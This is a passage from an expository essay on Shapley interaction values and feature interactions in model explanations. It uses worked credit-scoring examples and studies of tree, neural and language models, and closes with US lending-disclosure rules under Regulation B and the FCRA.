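The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens set out in 1999, averages it over contexts:

*I*(*i*, *j*) = Σ [|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(*T*), summed over all sets *T* that contain neither *i* nor *j*.

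The weights come from treating *i* and *j* as a single item, placing it in a random order with the other factors, and counting how often exactly the members of *T* come before it. Larger groups use a longer alternating sum with similar weights, and for a single factor the index is the Shapley value.

*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) lists the four axioms that uniquely determine this index. Three generalize Shapley's linearity, symmetry and null-player conditions. The fourth is recursive and relates larger groups to smaller ones. For a pair *i* and *j*, the index must equal *i*'s Shapley value when *j* is always present, minus its Shapley value when *j* is always absent.

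The index doesn't satisfy efficiency, so its numbers don't add up to the score. In model 1, the two factors get their Shapley values of 30 each and the pair gets 40, for a total of 100. This is 40 points too high because each Shapley value already includes half of the interaction.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, remove this double counting. If the explanation stops at pairs, they replace each factor's entry with

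φᵢ − ½ Σ *I*(*i*, *j*), summed over all the other factors *j*.

In model 1 this gives 30 − 20 = 10, as in the table above. They call the results *n*-Shapley values, where *n* is the size of the largest group in the explanation, whereas the formulas here use *n* for the number of factors. With groups of at most one factor, the results are ordinary Shapley values. With groups of up to two, they are the interaction values that Lundberg and others had already proposed for tree models. For larger groups, the corrections use the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6.

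The Shapley-Taylor index, from 2020, starts from the requirement that the entries add up. Its distinguishing rule is that interactions among more factors than the explanation allows are credited only to groups of the maximum size. Smaller groups get exactly their dividends, so if the limit is pairs, a factor's entry is the number of points it adds alone. The name refers to Taylor series, in which the early terms are exact derivatives at a starting point and the last term accounts for the remainder.

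Faith-Shap, from 2023, is a form of curve fitting. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, write it as the choice of entries *I*(*S*), for groups up to the limit, that minimizes

Σ *w*(*T*) × [*v*(*T*) − Σ *I*(*S*)]²,

where the outer sum runs over all subsets *T* of the factors and the inner sum over the allowed groups *S* inside *T*. In words, someone who adds up the entries for any combination of factors should get as close as possible to the model's real output for that combination. The weights *w* come from Shapley's formula and force an exact match when all the factors are present or none are. Kim and Lee describe Faith-Shap as the only Shapley interaction index with this best-fit property.

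All the rules that add up refine the same Shapley values. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) proves that if an explanation stops at pairs, a factor's Shapley value equals its own entry plus half the entry of each pair that includes it. The rules differ only in how much of that value they assign to the factor itself and how much to its pairs.

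### When the explanation stops too early

Suppose three factors add 60 points when all are present and nothing otherwise. An explanation that allows groups of three can show this exactly, with one entry of 60 and zeros everywhere else. An explanation that stops at pairs has to assign the 60 points to single factors or pairs instead.

For any two of the factors, the discrete derivative is 0 when the third is absent and 60 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single unit, and the third factor comes before that unit in half of all orders, so the index for each pair is 30. Each factor has a Shapley value of 20 and belongs to two pairs, so its 2-Shapley entry is 20 − ½(30 + 30) = −10. The Shapley-Taylor index orders the three factors separately and counts the third as present only if it comes before both of the others. This happens in a third of all orders, so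 each pair gets 20 and each factor gets 0.

Faith-Shap gives −10 and +30 here, like the *n*-Shapley values. With four factors that add 60 points only when all are present, the three rules all disagree:

| | Three factors: each factor | Three factors: each pair | Four factors: each factor | Four factors: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*-Shapley | −10 | +30 | −15 | +20 |
| Faith-Shap | −10 | +30 | −12 | +18 |
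| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +20 | 0 | +10 |

Adding any of the three factors either leaves the risk score unchanged or raises it by 60. A reader who saw "missed payment: −10" would naturally but wrongly conclude that the missed payment had lowered her score.

The curve-fitting view explains the −10. If each factor's entry is *a* and each pair's entry is *b*, the entries must total 60, so 3*a* + 3*b* = 60 and *b* = 20 − *a*. The entries then predict *a* points for an applicant with one factor and 2*a* + *b* = *a* + 20 points for an applicant with two. Both should be zero. With three factors the weights are equal, so the best fit minimizes *a*² + (*a* + 20)², which gives *a* = −10. This fit is off by 10 points for everyone with one or two factors. Shapley-Taylor's entries are right for applicants with one factor but off by 20 for those with two, which gives twice the total squared error. The −10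 is therefore a correction that makes the other entries fit better, and it has no meaning on its own.

Even a truncated explanation can improve on Shapley values. If the applicant gets rid of one factor, she gains 60 points, but the gain implied by her Shapley values is only 20. It is 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 with the Shapley-Taylor entries and −10 + 30 + 30 = 50 with the other two rules. For the effect of a factor alone, Shapley-Taylor is exactly right and the others are off by 10. So the choice of rule depends on the question, as does the choice between the alone and removal shares.

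### The link with additive models

These problems disappear if the explanation allows groups of features as large as the largest interaction in the model. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this using generalized additive models (GAMs), which are usually sums of curves. They broaden the term, calling a model a GAM of order *n* if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most *n* features. An ordinary scorecard has order 1, and a model that adds a few pairwise terms has order 2. Every model has an order no greater than its number of features.

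Bordt and von Luxburg proved that for a GAM of order *n*, the *n*-Shapley values are the model's terms, evaluated for the applicant. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give the same numbers. Ordinary Shapley values are the case *n* = 1, so they describe an additive model perfectly, even if its terms curve sharply. To check this, they trained an additive model on US census data about travel to work and ran standard SHAP software on it. The values for individual people fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

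The theorem also gives a practical test, because if two of the rules give different results for an applicant, the model must contain interactions among more features than the explanation allows. Plots of Shapley values can also reveal such interactions. In an additive model, everyone of the same age gets the same Shapley value for age. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted these values for a model that predicts income from ten features and found a wide scatter at each age. The scatter came from interactions that the explanation had included in the value for age. It shrank and finally vanished as they allowed the explanation to use groups of two, then four, then all ten features.

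The theorem holds when absent features take their values from a reference population without regard to correlation. If the explanation conditions on the known features instead, the theorem holds only when the features are independent.

The "terms of the model" also depend on the reference, because a function with interactions can be split into a sum in many ways. In model 1, the entries are 10, 10 and 40 against a clean applicant. Against the population used earlier, in which half of applicants have high utilization and a tenth have missed a payment, they are 7, 27 and 18. The interaction falls from 40 points to 18 for the same model and applicant. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each way of filling in absent features corresponds to exactly one way of splitting the model into terms. An explanation that includes interactions therefore still requires a choice of reference.

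### The cost of larger groups

Twelve features form 66 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. If the explanation covers groups of every size, *d* features form 2 to the power *d* subsets, which is 4,096 for 12 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Even ordinary Shapley values become hard to compute as features are added, because their formula runs over all subsets. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) note in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that exact calculation is generally feasible only for models with a structure that an algorithm can exploit, such as decision trees and linear models.

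Interactions are easier to compute for trees because each leaf depends only on the features along the path to it. Muschalik and colleagues use this in TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that passes through each tree once and updates the values for groups of features as it reaches them. For a model with 20 features, pairs take about 19 times as much computation as single Shapley values, and triples take 171 times as much. The algorithm was roughly 10,000 times faster than naive calculation on German Credit, which has 20 features, but no faster on a housing dataset with eight. It covers all the indices above except Faith-Shap, for which it can compute values only for groups of the largest size allowed.

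Kim and Lee's method, from January 2026, computes Faith-Shap exactly for any type of model. The correction for oversized groups depends only on how many features each group contains, so the algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep track of two counts. It stores this calculation in a compact form called a tensor train. For 20 features and groups of up to three, it took about 8 seconds, while the existing exact programs ran out of memory or took more than an hour.

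The computation still grows exponentially with the number of features, because the method needs *v*(*T*) for every subset. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and Kim and Lee averaged over 100 background cases for each, so explaining one prediction requires about 105 million model outputs. They put the practical limit at around 25 features.

A language model's input can contain thousands of words, so listing every subset is impossible. Sparse methods assume that only a few groups of words matter and search for them with a limited number of model runs. Oh (2026) reports in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that researchers scaled this approach to large language models in 2025. Witter and colleagues describe a related shortcut, in which researchers fit an auxiliary model to the outputs for sampled subsets and calculate Shapley values from that model. Sparse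 methods rely on the assumption that few groups matter, so they could fail to explain an output that depends a little on very many combinations.

Sampling creates another problem, since *v*(*T*) is usually an average over a sample of background cases. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of only a single interaction. When they used too few samples, the estimates showed smaller interactions that didn't exist. With enough samples, they recovered a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but couldn't measure it accurately, even with a million samples. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) also reports that its method found interactions in additive models, though some of these may be real interactions that come from the choice of scale.

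### Explanations that guarantee the decision

Instead of assigning points, an explanation can name the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the values of the other features. Suppose again that the lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more. Under model 3, high utilization alone is enough, since it adds 60 points. Under models 1 and 2, the explanation must name both marks. This kind of explanation is easy to understand and doesn't require dividing the points into shares.

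Such a set is fairly easy to find for an additive model. One calculates how far each feature could move the score toward the opposite decision, then leaves out the features with the smallest effects until leaving out another could reverse the outcome. This procedure fails when features interact, because the worst value for one feature depends on the values of others.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that interactions can make a model's decisions much harder to explain. They study neural additive models, in which small neural networks supply the terms, and measure difficulty by how many times one has to check that no allowed change of inputs would reverse the decision. For a purely additive network, the number of checks grows in proportion to the network's size. If terms can involve several features, the problem is as hard as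 it is for an unrestricted neural network, and the number of checks grows exponentially in the worst case (under standard assumptions in complexity theory). This is true even when the number of features in each term is kept below a fixed limit. The theorem doesn't establish the result for a limit of two, so it leaves open whether pairs alone cause the difficulty.

The same paper describes two ways to avoid the problem. The first uses a stricter guarantee, which allows a feature that appears in several terms to take a different value in each. A real feature can't do this, but the assumption lets the algorithm examine each term separately, and any set that passes the stricter test also passes the ordinary one. The second uses a model whose features fall into small clusters, with interactions only inside a cluster. The number of checks is then proportional to the size of the model again, and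 the answer is the true minimum.

Refaeli and colleagues tested the clustered version with pairwise terms. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit lines, the smallest guaranteed explanations contained 21 percent of the features on average, compared with 55 and 62 percent for two simpler search methods. On German Credit, they contained 31 percent, compared with 66 and 55 percent. An explanation for HELOC took about 12 minutes on average, which may be acceptable for an audit but is slow for a lender with many applicants. The guarantee covers only inputs within a set distance of the applicant's own. For credit, the clustered design seems the most useful result here because it shows that a model can have interactions and still allow short, exact explanations.

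### Can people use the result?

A correct explanation may still be too long to read. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from ten features. A full set of *n*-Shapley values for one day has 1,024 entries, 751 of them nonzero. The list of ordinary Shapley values is short but puzzling, since it counts winter in favor of rentals and a mild temperature against them. Xu and colleagues instead group the features that interact and give each group a single value. The main entries for that day are "warm and dry for winter" and "a Saturday with little wind".

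This approach would list the two marks separately in credit model 2 and as one entry of 60 points in models 1 and 3. Xu and colleagues also report how far a group's joint effect differs from the sum of its separate effects, which would be +40 in model 1 and −60 in model 3. I suspect many lenders could accept a list like this, because it still looks like a list of factors. The approach's main weakness is that each feature can belong to only one group.

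Some evidence suggests that people do better with additive explanations even when those explanations are less accurate. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared additive explanations of whole models with non-additive ones, such as decision trees. The non-additive explanations tended to match the models more closely, but machine-learning practitioners in the user study were better able to use the additive ones for various tasks.

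An additive summary fitted to the whole model can be much more faithful to it than one assembled from individual explanations. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive models, with one curve for each feature, to imitate neural networks. For a network that predicted loan risk scores, the best imitation had a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 4.8 for curves made by averaging Shapley values.

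The user study supports additive explanations, but it doesn't settle the matter for credit. The participants were practitioners trying to understand a whole model, while a refused applicant wants to understand one decision. Trees are also harder to read than a short list with one or two joint entries. A small pilot in *LIMEtree* (2020) had a similar limitation. Eight people, six of them with a machine-learning background, compared LIME explanations with small decision trees, and all eight found it difficult or very difficult to extract explanations from the trees by hand. Neither study tested Shapley interaction values. Muschalik and colleagues, who work on these values, call for user studies on whether larger groups of features improve understanding.

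In their example from German Credit, the loan amount had a strong effect for one applicant, but only in combination with other features. It raised the model's output in combination with the installment rate and lowered it in combination with the length of the loan. A reader who saw only the Shapley value for the amount would see the net result of these two effects, whereas showing the interactions could reveal both.

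### What a pair's number leaves out

Even a reader who is comfortable with pairs may misinterpret their numbers. Oh, in August 2026, gave an example that translates easily into credit. Take again the lender that refuses people with either mark, with all four combinations equally common, and add a second lender that refuses only people with both. Compare an applicant to the first lender who has both marks with an applicant to the second who has high utilization and a clean payment record. For the chance of refusal, the pairwise values are

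1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 for the first applicant, and

0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for the second.

The numbers are the same for both applicants, but their situations differ. Either the missed payment or the high utilization would be enough to deny the first applicant, so she has to fix both to get a loan. The second applicant's utilization has no effect while her payment record is clean, so she will be approved as long as she keeps paying on time.

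Oh proposes to label each feature by how it acts in a particular prediction. The method compares its effect alone with its effect in context, which are the alone and removal measures from the start, averaged over a sample of background cases. It also measures how much of the output the remaining features produce without it. There are six labels:

- Inactive: the feature has no relevant effect either way.
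- Standalone: its effect is about the same alone and in context.
- Amplified: its effect is larger in context.
- Redundant: its effect is smaller in context because the other features already do much of the same work.
- Gated: its effect is smaller in context because another feature switches it off.
- Reversed: its effect changes direction in context.

In a comparison with a clean applicant, high utilization would be called "amplified" in model 1, "standalone" in model 2 and "redundant" in model 3. Many people would probably find these words easier to use than +40, 0 and −60.

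Oh tested the labels on random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks trained on artificial data, where the correct answer was known. A method that used only a feature's own entry and its pairwise value never identified a redundant or gated feature correctly. This comparison is slightly harsh, since guessing between the two would have been right about half the time. The new method was right for 74 percent of the redundant features, 76 percent of the gated ones, and 86 to 88 percent of all cases. When Oh applied the same rules to a full set of Shapley interaction values, including those of the remaining features, the best version reached 88 to 91 percent. The Shapley values therefore contain the information, but a reader can't get it from the pair's value alone.

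On real data, 45 to 57 percent of pairs of features with nearly the same SHAP value received different labels. This is probably the best argument for reporting something about interactions, because an applicant may need to respond differently to two factors with equal SHAP values.

The labels require someone to decide how small an effect is too small to mention. When Oh set this threshold very low, the labels for trained models matched the correct ones only 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent at the standard setting. The labels take little computation, about 3,700 model runs for 12 features and 100 background cases. In the example where three factors add 60 points only when combined, each factor would be labeled "amplified", which describes it much better than −10. The label doesn't show which other factors are involved, so Oh adds a second step that computes pairwise values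 for the features with the strongest interactions.

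## How much do trained models rely on interactions?

Labels such as "amplified" and "redundant" are useful only if real models contain interactions that matter. A model may be able to represent interactions but hardly use them on real data. It may also use them heavily for a few applicants and not at all for the rest, in which case its average reliance on interactions will be low even though some individual explanations are badly wrong. An evaluation therefore needs separate evidence on whether the model can represent interactions, how much it uses them, and how much they affect an individual applicant's result.

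### How networks and trees combine features

A neural network consists of many small units. The most common kind, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let *x*₁ be 1 for high utilization and *x*₂ be 1 for a missed payment, with 0 for their absence. A unit that computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) outputs 1 for an applicant with both marks and 0 for everyone else. One such unit is enough to produce all three credit models:

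score = *a* × *x*₁ + *a* × *x*₂ + *I* × max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1),

where *a* is 10, 30 or 60 and *I* is 40, 0 or −60. The weight on the unit is the interaction.

A unit with several inputs doesn't always create an interaction. If it computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), its outputs for the four kinds of applicant are 0, 1, 1 and 2. These are additive because the sum is never negative, so the cut-off never takes effect. Counting a network's connections therefore can't show how much it relies on interactions, because that depends on the inputs it receives. Lewontin made a similar point about organisms observed in a narrow range of environments.

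A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and outputs the number at the leaf it reaches, so a tree that is *k* tests deep can combine at most *k* features. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses this limit to separate boosted trees into terms. It assigns each leaf that depends on one feature to that feature's curve, each leaf that depends on two features to a pairwise term, and so on. Trees of depth 1 therefore give an additive model, and trees of depth 2 give an additive model with pairwise terms, no matter how many trees the lender adds together. Depth sets only the maximum, so a deeper tree can still be additive. For example, a tree that tests utilization and then missed payments, with leaves worth 0, 30, 30 and 60 points, is equivalent to model 2.

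Transformers, the networks behind language models, combine inputs by multiplying them. To process a word, their attention layers compute a weight for each word in the text by multiplying numbers derived from the two words, then multiply that weight by other numbers. A product is an interaction, since with inputs of 0 or 1, *x*₁ × *x*₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

Part of the transformer's design favors additivity. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the final prediction comes from that sum. This doesn't make the network additive in its inputs, because each layer also takes the running sum as its input, so what it adds depends on what earlier layers added. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) proves that contributions at a given layer have exactly additive effects if all later computation is linear. In a real transformer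 it isn't linear, so how far the effects depart from additivity has to be measured.

### How much of the variation comes from single features?

The usual measurement applies Fisher's analysis of variance to a model's predictions. It splits the model into terms,

*f*(*x*) = average + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + higher-order terms,

and reports how much of the predictions' variance comes from each kind of term.

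*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) did this for one type of boosted model on 35 regression tasks. These are the medians across tasks:

| Part of the model | Share of the predictions' variance |
|---|---|
| Single features | 0.95 |
| Pairs | 0.057 |
| Three or more features | 0.008 |

The shares can total more than 1 because the parts may be correlated. Single features and pairs together reproduced a median of 99.2 percent of the variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports a weaker result for a wider range of models. In four model families, single features and pairs accounted for more than 80 percent of the variance on every dataset, so higher-order effects could still be substantial on some of them.

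These figures suggest that a typical model of tabular data is mostly additive, even when its design allows complicated interactions. But a small share of variance can matter for accuracy. In the first study, removing the terms with three or more features raised the typical error on new cases by a median of 4.1 percent, and on four tasks by between 252 and 1,981 percent.

Both can happen because the effect of removing higher-order terms depends on how much variance the full model leaves unexplained. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 100 and the higher-order terms correctly explain 0.8 of it. If the full model leaves 20 unexplained, removing those terms raises this to 20.8, and the typical error (the square root) rises by 2 percent. If the full model leaves only 0.1 unexplained, removing them raises it to 0.9 and the typical error triples. Interactions that explain a tiny share of the variance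 are therefore crucial when the outcome is almost perfectly predictable. Loan defaults are much harder to predict, so credit scoring is probably closer to the first case.

Removing terms from a trained model also exaggerates how much the task requires them. On one task, the full model's typical error was 1.10 decibels, and it rose to 3.41 when the terms beyond pairs were removed. A different model trained without those terms had an error of 1.55 decibels. The full model therefore relied on higher-order terms for effects that curves and pairs could mostly have captured if training had allowed only those.

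Bordt and von Luxburg found another sign that models use more interactions than they need. They calculated the average order of a model's terms, weighted by size. For an applicant with both marks, compared with a clean one, this average would be 1.67 in model 1, 1 in model 2 and 1.33 in model 3. They tested four types of classifier on four datasets, including German Credit, and the average order varied widely. Some interaction seemed necessary for the best accuracy on the more complex datasets. But the nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases, had a very high average order and tended to be less accurate than a purely additive model.

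### Small shares and large individual effects

Shares of variance describe a population, and they can hide exactly the cases in which an additive explanation fails. Suppose a tenth of applicants have high utilization, a tenth have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The three credit models then compare as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from single features | 73% | 100% | 95% |
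| Variance from the interaction | 27% | 0% | 5% |
| Interaction for an applicant with both marks | +40 | 0 | −60 |
| Points she gains by fixing one mark | 50 | 30 | 0 |

Of the three models, Model 3 has the largest interaction in points. For the 1 percent of applicants who have both marks, the interaction is as large as the whole score. Because so few applicants have both, the model still looks 95 percent additive, about the same as the median task in the boosted-model study.

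Lenders mostly have to explain bad outcomes, so the people who receive explanations are not a random sample of applicants. They may often be people with several problems at once. For example, if the lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more under model 1, everyone refused has both marks. The interaction supplies 40 of the 60 points for each of them, although it accounts for only 27 percent of the variance across all applicants.

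For other applicants, a large interaction in the model makes no difference at all. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) writes the difference between a declined applicant D and an approved applicant A, under a model with the term *b*₁₂*x*₁*x*₂, as two separate effects plus

*b*₁₂ × (*x*₁ᴰ*x*₂ᴰ − *x*₁ᴬ*x*₂ᴬ).

If the declined applicant has only one mark and the approved applicant has none, the product is zero for both. The interaction therefore doesn't affect the comparison, however large *b*₁₂ is, and the additive explanation is exact.

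### A benchmark of individual explanations

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Alicja Gosiewska and Przemyslaw Biecek tried to count how often interactions affect individual cases. In one of their examples, a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 percent chance of survival. If the explanation adds his class before his age, second class lowers his chances by 7 percentage points and his age raises them by 81. If it adds his age first, age raises them by 27 points and second class raises them by 48. The order matters because being in second class helped children much more than it helped adults. SHAP gives his class +24 points, which hides the difference between the two orders.

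The benchmark covers four models trained on each of 28 public datasets: a random forest and boosted trees of depth 1, 2 and 3. It includes explanations of 50 predictions from every model, 5,600 in total. The explanation method calculates the separate effect of each feature and the interaction of each pair, then goes through them all from largest to smallest. Two features enter the explanation as a pair only if their interaction is larger than the separate effect of either one.

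The paper states that about 71 percent of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in its tables add up to 2,036 explanations, or 36 percent.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | 15% |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | 33% |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The 15 percent for trees of depth 1 is a reason for caution, because those models are additive and so contain no interactions. Three datasets account for 150 of these 205 cases, which Gosiewska and Biecek attribute to correlations between features.

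The method can miss important interactions too. Compared with the earlier population, where half of applicants have high utilization, the applicant with both marks had separate effects of 7 and 27 points under model 1 and an interaction of 18. Because 18 is less than 27, the method would list the missed payment on its own and report no interaction. The method also sets no minimum size for an interaction, so it can count a pair of nearly irrelevant features if their interaction is small but their separate effects are even smaller. The 36 percent is best read as the rough share of cases where some pair's interaction is larger than either feature's separate effect. It doesn't measure how many people were misled.

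On German Credit, the dataset closest to the subject, the method found interactions in 17 of 50 explanations for trees of depth 2, 13 for depth 3, 14 for the random forest, and none for the additive model. These results are better evidence than the overall total because the method produced no false positives on the additive model. They suggest that for roughly three in ten loan applicants in this data, a non-additive model combines some pair of features in a way that separate contributions describe poorly.

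### Language models

Interactions are more useful to models that process language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". An additive explanation of a model that rates film reviews assigns positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", though neither word is positive by itself.

Kang and colleagues measured how much models rely on interactions by masking random subsets of the input and recording how the output changed. They then fitted explanations that used groups of up to one, two, three or four parts of the input, and checked how much of the variation in the model's output on new masked inputs each explanation could predict. The tasks were rating short film reviews, with words as the parts, and answering questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as the parts.

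| Share of variation predicted | Single parts | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Multi-step questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

An additive explanation is a fair approximation for the short reviews, but it misses most of what the model does on the multi-step questions. This makes sense because a sentence that supplies half of an answer is of little use without the other half. The single-part figures are the best that any additive explanation achieved. SHAP values scored 0.62 on the reviews and −1.09 on the questions, so using them to predict the output for masked questions would have been less accurate than always guessing the average.

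These models were small even for 2025. Random masking also produces text that nobody would write, so the results describe behavior on damaged inputs as well as real ones. SHAP has the same weakness when it fills in feature values that produce impossible applicants.

Although interactions are important in these models, there seem to be few of them relative to the number possible. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations with about 200 terms were as accurate as much longer ones, even for film reviews of 256 to 512 words. Large interactions also usually had smaller ones inside them. When a group of words was among the most important, more than 80 percent of the groups made by dropping one word were too. An algorithm can therefore find interactions with much less computation by building up from small groups.

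In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), Zhang, Ren and Lou report similar results for image models and for language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose about ten parts of each input, which allows roughly 2,000 possible terms. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 terms had a noticeable effect, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.997). Larger models did not need noticeably more terms than smaller ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found that the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions left minimal error.

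How many interactions a model has depends on what counts as one. Zhang and colleagues allow both "and" terms and "or" terms, which apply when at least one part of a group is present. Model 3 then needs one term, "either mark: 60", instead of the three entries 60, 60 and −60. With ten factors, a single "or" term replaces 1,023 "and" terms. Butler and colleagues use terms that depend on whether the number of masked words in a group is odd or even. With these terms, an effect that requires four words together also produces equally large terms for every smaller group of those words. So their finding that large interactions contain smaller ones is compatible with combinations in which the smaller groups have no effect of their own.

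The theory behind sparsity also assumes part of what it is meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues assume that a model's average confidence rises steadily and smoothly as it receives more of the input, which they find is true of most inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) includes the condition that interactions above a certain order have negligible effects. These assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, but a result that depends on them can't show that a particular credit model has few interactions.

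Even where sparsity holds, it justifies a short list of factors and combinations of factors, not a list of separate factors alone. In the double negative example, a single interaction makes the additive explanation wrong.

Many of the interactions in a trained model may also be accidents of its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model of the same design on the test data and checked which effects appeared in both models. More than 70 percent of the effect of single parts appeared in both, compared with 33 percent for groups of six. A developer could take this as a reason to remove high-order interactions. But if a person's result depended on one, the explanation still has to include it, because an accidental interaction changes a score as much as a meaningful one.

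### Small changes look more additive

Interactions inside a network follow a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues studied sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's internal state that researchers can often interpret. For each prompt, they removed various subsets of the 16 most active features and measured the change in the model's behavior. Adding up the features' separate effects ranked the subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including interactions between pairs raised the average to 0.996, and the correlation improved in all 18 combinations of model and behavior.

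The additive approximation did much worse when Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 directions to steer a model's answers to 1,400 exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64 percent of the variation unexplained, and including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39 percent. The two experiments differ in several ways, so the size of the change to the model may not be the only reason. But they also found that removing only half of each internal feature's contribution brought the effects closer to additive in eight of nine settings.

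Interactions should matter less for small changes in the inputs than for large ones. If two inputs start at zero and both rise by δ, a term *c* × *x*₁ × *x*₂ adds *c* × δ², while the separate effects grow in proportion to δ. Halving the change therefore halves the separate effects but quarters the interaction. An additive explanation may predict quite well what happens if an applicant pays off a little debt, and still fail when used to compare her with an approved applicant who differs from her in many ways, which is the comparison refused applicants usually get.

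### Interactions in the features themselves

None of the measurements above comes from a model that a lender uses to decide real applications. German Credit is a public teaching dataset, and the 35 regression tasks range from auctions to ship engines. The results are a reasonable guide to models built on similar tables of ready-made features, but such tables already hide some interactions.

Credit utilization contains an interaction, because it is a balance divided by a limit. Suppose a scorecard adds one risk point for each percentage point of utilization. Raising a card's limit from $1,000 to $2,000 lowers the score by 45 points for someone who owes $900 and by 5 points for someone who owes $100. The effect of the limit depends on the balance, so the two interact. The scorecard is still additive in utilization, because the feature's designer built the interaction into the input. How much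 a model relies on interactions therefore depends partly on how much work people put into its features before training.

A deep network that reads a customer's raw transactions would have to do this work itself. Its inputs would be hundreds of dated amounts and descriptions, and the meaning of each would often depend on others. A large withdrawal means something different the day after a salary payment than after three months without one. Such a model would probably rely on interactions about as much as models do on the multi-step questions, rather than as little as they do on the tables, and even an accurate share for a single transaction would tell the customer very little. A lender could describe the model using familiar summaries, such as income or missed payments, but the lender would first have to show that these account for the score, because they would not be the model's inputs.

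Any lender can run these tests on its own model. It could take the applicants it refused, change each applicant's main factors separately and then together, and record how often the separate effects don't sum to the combined effect. The average share of variance among all applicants would be easiest to produce but least informative.

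## What does the law make lenders explain?

No US rule requires a lender to run such tests or to report how much its model relies on interactions. A lender's duty to explain a refusal comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and an official commentary on it.

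The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that covers notices, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, the notice must either give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or tell the applicant that she can get them by asking within 60 days. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that her score was too low. The duty is lighter in some cases. For example, a business with more than $1 million in revenue gets written reasons only if it asks.

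The commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains the details that matter most for complex models:

- The regulation sets no number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant won't see the connection with credit risk, as with "age of automobile".
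- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

A notice can therefore be accurate and still give the applicant very little information. High utilization and a missed payment are true reasons for a high risk score in all three credit models, so a notice that lists them without numbers is accurate for all three. But it doesn't show how much she would gain by fixing one of them, which is where the models differ. If the model has a U-shaped curve for utilization, the word "utilization" doesn't even show whether she used too much of her credit or too little.

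The accuracy rule seems to exclude one way of computing Shapley values. Values that condition on an applicant's known features can attribute part of the score to a feature the model doesn't use, so a lender that based its reasons on them might name a factor its system never scored.

### Key factors and their order

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second list. If a lender refuses credit based even partly on a credit report, U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports* requires it to disclose the credit score it used and related information, including the score's "key factors". U.S. Code's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines these as the reasons that lowered this person's score, "listed in the order of their importance" based on their effect on it. The list may include at most four factors, plus the number of recent credit inquiries if that was also a key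 factor.

Neither law requires lenders to give percentages or the number of points each factor took off the score. A model notice from the Federal Reserve (2011) has spaces for the score, its date and its range, followed by blank lines for the key factors, with no column for their shares. The CFPB's sample form for Regulation B simply has a section for the principal reasons. FICO therefore publishes its 35 percent figure for payment history voluntarily.

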